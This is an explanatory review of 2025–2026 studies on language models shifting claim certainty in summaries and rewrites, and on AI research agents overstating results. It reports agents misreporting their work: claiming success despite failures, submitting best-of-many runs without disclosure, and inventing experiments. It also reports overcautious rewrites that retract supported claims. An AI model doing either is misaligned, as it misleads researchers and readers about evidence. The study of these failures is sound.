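A paper's abstract may state its main result more strongly than its discussion does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each stated the main result. In six of the journals, including *Healthcare*, *Molecules* and *Electronics*, the discussion had the weakest claims. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

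This matters because models often have to rely on the abstract when the full paper is paywalled. If the caveats are only in the discussion, even a summary faithful to the abstract would be too strong. Thelwall didn't test any summaries, so this effect on them is an inference. The ratings also come from one model and one publisher, and no human checked them. Thelwall argues that a check was unnecessary because the question was how models read the text, but human readers might not see the same difference. Claim strength is closer to certainty than to breadth, so the finding is only indirect evidence against Grawitch.

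Models can broaden findings even with access to the full text. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models whole articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles.

### How readers take the broader wording

The effect of a shift also depends on the reader. The 2026 study of generics by Peters and colleagues also included past-tense versions of its 18 conclusions. Participants rated how broadly each conclusion applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and past-tense versions averaged 0.36 points lower than generic ones. The drop was about half a point larger for psychologists than for laypeople, who still read past-tense claims quite broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested that developers make their models summarise studies in the past tense. That would keep summaries closer to their sources, but it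 may help the public less than it helps specialists.

The same study asked participants how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 6% picked the unqualified generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred to begin with "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of its 50 runs, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked it in 4%, but an earlier DeepSeek model had broadened most of the restricted abstracts when asked for accuracy, so a model's choice from a list may not reliably predict what it writes.

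### Newer models

The ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. But that test used a single article, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports the closest later test. The study used language models to search the documents cited in long, multi-source reports for evidence for and against each main conclusion. Another model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. This comes closer to the question that Peters and Chin-Yee set aside, because it compares a claim with the evidence as well as with the wording of its source. Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its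 conclusions on every set of questions. The rate was about a quarter for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% or more for Gemini Deep Research. Claude's advantage in the 2025 study evidently didn't carry over to this task. Because the reports combine many sources, these figures don't measure how the same models would summarise a single paper.

Models can also be too cautious. *CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash to label the strength of the evidence behind 96 conclusions. When the models could choose only "moderate" or "weak", their agreement with human labels averaged 0.53, where 1 is perfect. When they could also choose "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", they used those labels heavily, which lowered the score to 0.22. The human labels included only the original two options, so every use of a new label counted as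 a mistake, and the drop probably overstates the models' excess caution. Still, the models readily expressed doubt when the task offered a label for it, and a plain request for a summary offers no such label.

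## How rewriting makes claims more or less certain

Unlike a summary, a paraphrase can keep everything in its source, including how sure the author was. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models preserve that certainty. In one of their examples, a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD without qualification. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the disease too early.

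### Measuring certainty distortion

Let *c*(*x*) be the certainty that a text *x* expresses, from 0 to 1. The change between an original *x*ₒ and a model's version *x*ₘ is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ).

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion (CD) as the share of text pairs in which certainty changed at all:

CD = E[1(δ ≠ 0)].

The term in brackets is 1 for a pair with a change and 0 for a pair without one, and E is the average. They also report increases (δ > 0) and decreases (δ < 0) separately. A slight change counts as much as a large one, and the measure does not account for whether the original was too confident.

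Scoring each text separately could miss small differences, so they estimated δ by comparing the two texts directly. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, the texts labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original. The model rated which text stated the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Because a text's position can bias a model's choice, they ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. They counted opposite answers as a tie, and if the answers differed only in strength, they used the milder one.

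To check this judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because one person's answer is a poor standard, Belem and colleagues measured how well each person's answers matched the average of everyone else's. The mean correlation was 0.34, while the model's correlation with the human average was 0.47. The model's answers matched the group average better than a typical person's did, but loosely enough that the share of changed texts is only a rough figure. The direction of the changes is probably more reliable, since random misjudgements should fall about equally in both directions.

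### Which way the claims moved

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for the *New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
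|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest figure, 75.3%, comes from news rewriting, where the Claude and Gemini models often adopted phrases such as "scientists have discovered". Journalists strengthen claims too, but the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of their sentences about these findings. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context and different aims. The news genre also can't explain the changes in plain paraphrases.

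Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. On the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it.

Hedged sentences have more room to become firmer than firm ones do, and this alone could make rewriting raise certainty more often than it lowers it. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of sentences with low and high certainty. On the scientific sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the hedged ones but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the firm ones. The two ranges should have been similar if room to change were the whole explanation.

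They also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times in a row. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round, but in the radiology sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while decreases stayed below 15% for every model except Llama. One possible reason is that the radiology text contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so more remained to be removed in later rounds. That difference is partly due to how the sentences were selected, since half of the radiology sentences were chosen for containing at least one such marker.

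The models also tended to increase certainty when rewriting longer texts. In 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, with between 3.1 and 11.3 increases for every decrease. These results are more tentative because people have not validated the judge on whole documents.

### What failed to prevent it

Setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims even more certain. In contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the same setting made broad conclusions in summaries less common. The two results are compatible if the models' most likely wording tends to be firmer than the original but no broader.

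Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving certainty. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of claims in 55.7% of outputs, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version. For radiology paraphrases, model size made no consistent difference.

Belem and colleagues then added three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content, and preserve the certainty of the original. With all three in place, the average rate of changes in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. Only the instruction about certainty removed the lean towards firmer claims. The remaining increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, but an author's most important claim could still come back too strong.

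### "More polished and compelling"

Authors often ask a model to improve their text as well as rephrase it. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gave two OpenAI models paragraphs that were already suitably hedged, along with the data behind them, and asked for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A script compared each revision with its original and recorded "drift" if the revision added a number that the data didn't support, gained promotional or comparative words such as "dramatically" or "outperforms", or had fewer hedges. The script recorded drift in all 45 revisions.

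GPT-4o mini and the newer GPT-5.2 both removed hedges, but only GPT-4o mini added many promotional or comparative words. Over 30 revisions, GPT-4o mini added 54 such words and removed 96 hedges, or 3.2 hedges per revision. Over 15 revisions, GPT-5.2 added only two such words but removed 55 hedges, or 3.7 per revision. An author who checked GPT-5.2's revisions only for inflated adjectives would have missed the removed hedges.

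The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The models revised only three paragraphs, five or ten times each, and the paragraphs and their data were synthetic. The script also doesn't check whether a hedge was needed, so trimming "may possibly" to "may" counts against the model. And because every version of the request included "compelling", the test can't separate the effect of that word from the effect of polishing. Jha and colleagues call the result preliminary.

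They ran the test to evaluate Paper Pilot, a set of rules and human approval steps meant to keep AI-assisted manuscripts tied to their evidence. When given a condensed version of the rules, neither model added promotional or comparative words, but 28 of 45 revisions still drifted and the models removed 40 hedges. The printed rules forbid outside citations and invented findings but don't mention hedges. Jha and colleagues suggest software that enforces the rules. Adding a rule about hedges would be easier, but results from Belem and colleagues suggest it would solve only part of the problem.

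A model asked only to correct grammar can also change a conclusion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT's release. One student argued that the perks of the cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, told to edit only the grammar, made the conclusion firmer by dropping "perhaps" and reversed the reason for it by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

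The model had also received an expert's comments on the essay, which may have prompted changes beyond grammar. Across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each revision moved the text in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and largely in a common direction. But that distance reflects changes in topic and style as well as certainty, so the study doesn't show how often a grammar edit makes a claim sound more certain.

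### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Machine-learning abstracts have contained fewer hedges since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as we would expect if authors use models that remove them. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared 16,754 conference papers from before the release with 28,192 from afterwards. In the abstracts, ten hedging words, including "may" and "suggest", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. The average abstract has 177 words, so hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost level, at 9.29 per 1,000 words before and 9.25 after.

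Jang and colleagues argue that a change in research norms would also have increased assertive words, so a drop in hedges without that increase points to language models. That inference is weak because authors might hedge less for other reasons, such as reporting more benchmark scores or facing more competition for conference places, without using "demonstrate" any more often. Hedging fell at each of the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a changing mix of conferences doesn't explain the trend. But the analysis doesn't identify which abstracts a model helped to write, or adjust for topic. A simple before-and-after comparison would also show a drop if hedging had started to decline years before ChatGPT.

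The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Suppose that share held for the whole later period, the models deleted every hedge from those abstracts, and nothing else changed. The rate would then be

0.775 × 1.88 ≈ 1.46,

which is almost exactly the observed 1.45. Models would have needed to remove practically every hedge from every abstract they substantially modified. Machine-learning authors may have used them more than that estimate implies, and lighter edits could have removed hedges too, but it seems likely that something else also contributed.

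### Models that add caution

Writing with a model can also make a text's position less definite. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. But participants chose how heavily to use it, so people with no firm opinion may have relied on it more.

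Liao, Huang and colleagues found in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026) that recent OpenAI models tend more strongly towards caution. They tested 12 models, eight GPT versions and four from other developers, on 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers, all first posted before ChatGPT's release. They gave each model one paragraph at a time, with a note on where it belonged in the paper, and asked the model to revise it so that it "holds up under peer review".

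The main measure was the number of ungrounded qualifications. These are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the model received. Such a sentence may state that the results do not establish something, raise a doubt that the source doesn't contain, or limit a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled every sentence without knowing who wrote it, which gave the rate

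*R* = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) / (number of words).

In a test with planted sentences, the labeller caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences. The rate of ungrounded qualifications was 0.04 in the authors' own paragraphs, 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.29 for GPT-5.5, 0.31 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.94 for GPT-6 Astra.

Liao and colleagues also tracked the 482 claims in the original paragraphs. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of them and retracted 7.9%, meaning that it denied the claim or wrote that the results had not shown it. No other model retracted more than 1%. One paper, on communication between cooperating software agents, stated that its results "imply that ACML is a general model". GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that the findings "do not establish general applicability". Two other labelling models found more retractions in a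 sample of the rewrites, so 7.9% is approximate, but they also found that GPT-6 Astra retracted the most.

How cautious the models were depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows the percentage of claims that two of the models softened or retracted under different prompts. These prompts also included an instruction not to add new results or citations, so the figures differ a little from those above.

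| Request | GPT-6 Astra softened | GPT-6 Astra retracted | Claude Opus 5.5 softened | Claude Opus 5.5 retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11 | 0.0 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33 | 6.0 | 15 | 0.2 |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33 | 9.5 | 15 | 1.1 |

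When the 12 models were asked only to polish, none of their rewrites had more ungrounded qualifications than the originals. Naming a reviewer's concerns increased these qualifications the most, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some under that prompt. The prospect of acceptance had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the models respond more to expected criticism than to the stakes.

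GPT-6 Astra also added ungrounded qualifications when the prompt asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph without mentioning reviewers. It added about 80% as many as it did for peer review, and retracted 6.6% of the claims.

Models retracted many more claims when they first wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round of this, the three newest GPT versions had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%.

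### Whether the caution was warranted

Retracting a claim may be the right change if the claim was oversold. The models were given only one paragraph, so two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers, using rewrites from the prompt about a reviewer's concerns. They independently judged whether the paper supported each of 58 claims, including all 46 that the tracking had marked as retracted.

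The two students were stricter than the tracker about what counts as a retraction, and agreed on only 18. Both considered 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary, and they disagreed about the other four. In one warranted case, the authors had said that some datasets were easier to interpret because they were simpler, but their paper never separated input length from the datasets' other features. None of the 18 concerned a claim that both students found supported.

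The model did weaken some good claims in other ways. Both students judged four of the changed claims fully supported and the changes to them unnecessary. In one paper, readability scores confirmed that lay summaries from the journal *eLife* simplify their articles more than the other summaries in the comparison do. GPT-6 Astra replaced this conclusion with a remark that authorship and length alone do not establish how much a summary simplifies.

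The added qualifications were not as good as the retractions. Two students checked 60 of them, from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant sentence was true but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already hedged the claim. The model was therefore fairly good at choosing which claims to withdraw, but most of the caveats it added only made the text longer.

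### AI reviewers and human readers

Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash review the rewrites on a ten-point scale. GPT-6 Astra's versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions. Because the two sets of versions differed in more than their caveats, another model then deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 rewrites by four models. Overall scores fell by 0.82 points on average, and soundness scores fell by 1.12.

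Trimming also shortened the text, and scores fell further in rewrites that removed more words, so lost content may explain part of the drop. But even among the one-third of rewrites that removed the fewest words, the overall score fell by 0.41. The AI reviewers appear to give higher scores for the qualifications themselves, although the PhD students had found most of them redundant.

Four senior PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs without knowing where they came from. They rated the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns as harder to read than the polished ones (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and the authors as less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5), though they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. The AI reviewers, in contrast, had rated the more heavily qualified versions as clearer. Four readers are too few to represent readers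 in general.

Reviews of real papers hint at a similar difference. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 human-written reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, with about 9,000 that a detector had classed as AI-generated. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to list poor clarity as a weakness. An author who uses one AI model to revise a paper for review by another could therefore make the paper harder for people to read without either model flagging the problem.

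### Why the studies point in different directions

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. GPT-5.4, the only model that both Belem and colleagues and Liao and colleagues tested, tended to lower certainty even without a reviewer in the prompt. When it rewrote findings as news, it raised certainty in 15.1% of cases and lowered it in 31.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 31.7% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 24.0%. But the developer alone doesn't determine the direction, since GPT-5.2, also an OpenAI model, removed hedges from every paragraph in the Paper Pilot test.

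Whether rewriting makes claims more or less certain also depends on the starting text. Jha and colleagues wrote paragraphs with many hedges, while Liao and colleagues used published paragraphs in which some claims were too strong. The same model could strengthen claims in the first set by removing hedges and weaken the overstated claims in the second.

The same instruction can have opposite effects on different tasks. A request for accuracy led most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study to write broader summaries, but led GPT-6 Astra to narrow and retract claims when it revised a paragraph. The models were also more than a year apart, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

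The results on polishing seem the hardest to reconcile. Jha and colleagues found that polishing changed every paragraph, while Liao and colleagues found that it added no caution, and both tested GPT-5.2. The requests differed slightly, since "Please polish it" isn't a request for a more compelling text. More importantly, the Paper Pilot script counted hedges that disappeared, while Liao and colleagues' rate counts qualifications in the finished text that the source doesn't support. If a model changes "may reduce" to "reduces" and adds nothing else, the script records drift, but the rate of ungrounded qualifications stays the same.

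A low rate under polishing therefore doesn't show that polishing leaves claims unchanged. In the same experiment, polishing softened 3% to 11% of the authors' claims, according to the claim tracking. The tracker could also label claims as strengthened, but Liao and colleagues don't report how often it did.

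## How research agents turn weak results into strong conclusions

In the rewriting studies, a person supplied a claim and a model changed its wording. A research agent also runs the experiment, interprets the results and writes the paper, so it can broaden a claim at several stages before anyone reads it.

Suppose an agent adds a new component to a program that identifies birds in photographs. Random choices during training affect the score, so the agent trains the original program (the baseline) and the new version three times each. One of the new version's runs crashes. The table shows how the agent's description of this result might change as it writes the report. The example is invented, but most of the changes resemble ones researchers have found in real systems.

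| File | Contents | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Baseline: 79.4%, 79.9%, 80.1%. New version: 81.2%, 79.2%, crash. | – |
| Report file | "Success: the new version reaches 81.2%, against a baseline average of 79.8%." | The best run stands for all three, and the crash is missing. |
| Outline | "Main result: the method improves accuracy." | The numbers and the birds are gone. |
| Draft | "The method consistently outperforms the baseline because it stabilises training." | The claim is firmer and has an untested explanation. |
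| Abstract | "We present the first method to stabilise training and improve image classification." | The claim covers all images and asserts novelty. |

Every number in the report file is correct, since one run did reach 81.2%. But the two completed runs average 80.2%, only 0.4 points above the baseline, and they differ by 2 points. The crash is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of stable training. A reader who compares the abstract with the draft will find little wrong, because the problem is visible only in the log.

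### What the report file leaves out

Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a research pipeline for *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, formed hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, revised failed ideas and outlined papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The agents shared a folder and chose which of its files to read.

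Three of the pipeline's four machine-learning projects failed. One was meant to combine a method that searches through possible future moves with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code dropped the search and used a simpler standard method. It reported that this "preserved the project's core 'joint optimization' idea". In another, the code gave the program zeros instead of the rewards it was supposed to learn from, and the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.

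Trehan and Chopra found that the models consistently reported success despite clear failures. They traced this to the models evaluating experiments from report files, which Claude Code wrote while it worked, instead of from the raw logs. The resulting text focused on positive headline figures and ignored fundamental problems. In the bird example, an evaluator with only the report file couldn't have known about the crash.

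This diagnosis is plausible, but it is based only on observation, because Trehan and Chopra didn't evaluate the same experiment with and without its logs. The evaluating agent also caught some failures. It called the search method's name a "misnomer" for what Claude Code had built, and it rated the project with the missing rewards "Low" for how faithfully it followed the plan.

### Choosing the best run

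A report can also mislead by presenting the best of many runs as typical. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

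Both models' write-ups overstated their results. In their summary of the test, Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the selection that the rules didn't allow.

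Selection can create an apparent gain from nothing. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and its scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected best score is then

- *μ* + 1.16*σ* for 5 runs
- *μ* + 1.54*σ* for 10 runs
- *μ* + 1.87*σ* for 20 runs.

If scores typically vary by one point between runs, the best of 20 runs will tend to beat the baseline's average by nearly two points even if the method has no effect. The agent can report that score correctly and still have no evidence that the method helps.

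Some systems build this kind of selection into their procedure. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, then edits the code until it beats the original method, making up to 50 attempts. A change that makes no real difference might still score slightly higher about half the time. If the attempts were independent, five such changes would produce at least one apparent improvement 97% of the time. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the system's successes may be due to chance and might not carry over to other datasets.

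*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents with human researchers. The team took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the output and, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, rejected both of the agents' papers.

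Those rejections are evidence of weak research but not of overselling, since an agent could accurately report its lack of progress. They also show that working code and a complete paper are weak evidence that an agent has answered its question. The graders could tell unusually well when an agent hadn't, because they had already worked on the same questions.

### From first draft to accepted paper

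Claude Code inflated claims further when it wrote the papers for Trehan and Chopra. It editorialised, describing work as "the first ever paper" in an area or claiming "seminal contributions", regardless of what the project had produced.

The fourth project led to a published paper. It began as a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The detector sent a model the same prompt several times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied, on the theory that answers to a jailbreak would vary more. It missed between 85% and 98% of the harmful prompts. Well-trained models often refused in almost the same words every time, so the detector classified the prompts as harmless. When the first experiment failed, the agent responsible for revisions changed the project into a study of why the detector fails. That was a reasonable response to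 a weak result, since the new question matched what the experiments could show.

Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including the paper. One of the three AI reviewers gave it a strong accept and found "no significant weaknesses". The other two AI reviewers and the human reviewer rated it a borderline accept and criticised its limited scope.

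The paper's abstract carefully limits its conclusion to one version of the detector: "for this SE variant", consistency "may not be a reliable signal". But that caution came partly from people. The first automated draft emphasised the positive aspects and played down substantial limitations. Trehan and Chopra had to identify faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results, and they used a round of editing to tone down optimistic claims. The paper's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline could have limited the claims by itself.

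The title, "Why Stronger Alignment Can Break Black-Box Jailbreak Detection", still goes further than the abstract. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, including refusing harmful requests. The planned test of whether stronger alignment weakens detection compared a 72-billion-parameter model with smaller ones, so any difference could be due to size rather than alignment. The title also refers to jailbreak detection in general, but the study found a fault in one kind of detector and reported that simpler ones did better.

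### Experiments that never happened

Miyai and colleagues used an AI system to generate six papers from each of three published papers. They chose the best of each six and compared those three with the code and results behind them. Two of the papers reported findings that weren't evident from their figures. Two also described additional experiments that the system had never run, although they had told the writing agent not to include nonexistent results.

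The claims about figures are overselling and the invented experiments are fabrication, but both can make the same weak result look stronger. The invented experiments tended to appear in analyses and ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), so a reader who checks only the main results would miss them.

Criticism could make the problem worse. When an AI reviewer complained during development that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score improved. The reviewer saw only the manuscript, so it couldn't tell invented ablations from real ones. For one of the three published papers, generated versions with higher AI review scores than the chosen one contained more false numbers and claims. In the rewriting tests, GPT-6 Astra responded to a reviewer's likely concerns by weakening claims, while the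 older Claude model in this system added evidence that didn't exist.

When a table of real results showed the new method ahead, the writing agent would also add a plausible explanation that it had no evidence for. Such an explanation widens the claim because it implies that the method will work wherever the same cause is present.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) tested such explanations against data. Coding agents received a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find out whether the arrival times of photons (particles of light) could distinguish events caused by muons from those caused by electrons.

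One measure that works is the share of an event's photons that arrive soon after the first:

*f*(*W*) = (photons arriving less than *W* after the first) / (all photons in the event).

When *W* is about 1 nanosecond, this share is higher for muons than for electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its path that sends light towards the detector produces a sharp early burst. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share distinguishes the two when the particle passes 10 or 20 metres from the detector. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per event, too few for a reliable estimate from one agent's data.

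Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, five times with each of four prompts.

| Prompt | What the agents got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research question only | One chose a different timing measure, explained it correctly and limited it to distances below 20 metres. | None chose the early-photon measure, and three gave an explanation that their own data contradicted. |
| Question plus five steps, including one to challenge the conclusions | None defended its final measure with a contradicted explanation. | Four used time windows too wide to show the difference and then dropped the measure. |
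| Formula and physics supplied | All five used the measure correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres. | – |
| Partly false background information | All five rejected the false part, and three found a timing measure that worked across the distances. | One defended its chosen measure with claims that its own data contradicted. |

The three agents that went wrong with the open question had noticed that early light matters, but they defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, the share of light in that window averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. This looks like a strong result, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper early burst. But in the same events, the share within 1 nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, so the muons had the sharper burst.

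The agents measured the share of photons that arrived in the first quarter of an event's duration, which was misleading because a single late photon can change the result. If nine photons are spread evenly over 8 nanoseconds, the first quarter contains about a quarter of them. If a tenth arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter becomes 15 nanoseconds long and contains nine of the ten, even though the early light hasn't changed. At 10 metres, electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so they had more chances of a late one. At 25 metres, where the counts were similar, the difference between the two kinds of event on this measure disappeared.

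Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt. In three of these eight runs, the agent got a correct result but gave an explanation that its data contradicted, bringing the total to seven of 28. In one, the agent predicted that electron light would always be more spread out than muon light, although its own table already showed the reverse at 20 and 25 metres. Workado likewise already had results that contradicted its broad claim.

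These runs show that the problem can occur, but seven of 28 isn't a reliable estimate of how often it does, because the runs cover one simulation and Eulig alone judged which explanations failed. Some agents also rejected false background information, which is evidence that the models aren't generally careless with data. But one of those agents corrected a false claim in its instructions and then made another about the measure it had chosen.

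### Wrong numbers and overbroad conclusions

The numbers in an agent's paper can be wrong, which is a separate problem from claims that are broader than the evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. To check whether the agents had made up their results, the researchers traced 211 reported results, from a sample of 18 submissions, back to the agents' files.

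Of the 211 results checked, 158 were traced to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files as measurements of something else, and six didn't appear at all. After adjustment for how the results were sampled, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attributed to the wrong measurement. The six missing values weren't necessarily fabricated, because an agent could have calculated a number without saving it or taken it from earlier literature.

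One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum computation by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Correcting this error might make the paper's conclusion stronger or weaker. Other mix-ups, such as reporting one run's score as the average over several, are more likely to exaggerate how reliable a result is.

In the bird example, tracing numbers to the log can catch a wrong figure but not every overly broad claim. If the report file gave 81.2% as the new version's average, the check would expose the mistake. "Reaches 81.2%" would pass, since one run did reach it. The broadest claim in the table, "Improves image classification", contains no number to trace.

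Some recent agents described their work much more accurately than others. When a judge model checked whether each paper matched its code, GPT-6 Astra failed none of the checks, while six of the nine agents failed between 56% and 84% of them. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason for caution, but the OpenAI agents' papers again had the fewest failures when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions. These checks don't show whether the papers' conclusions were too broad.

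### Countermeasures and their tests

Researchers have tried several ways to keep agents' conclusions closer to their results, but few have compared a countermeasure with a control. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators read raw logs and original data instead of summaries. Doing so would help with the missing crash in the bird example, but they didn't measure how much it helped in their own pipeline. They list controlled experiments as future work.

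Miyai and colleagues tried to stop the writing agent from inventing experiments. They told it not to make up data when a reviewer asked for something it didn't have, and they gave it structured summaries that described each experiment and its outcome in detail. They considered the summaries particularly important because the agent still tended to invent results when it had too little correct information. Some fabrication remained in the final papers despite both measures, and the researchers don't report how often it occurred with and without them.

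Separate critic agents have had mixed results. The evaluating agent in Trehan and Chopra's pipeline caught two failed experiments but missed faulty outputs in the project that became the accepted paper. In Miyai and colleagues' system, the critic's comments prompted some of the fabrication.

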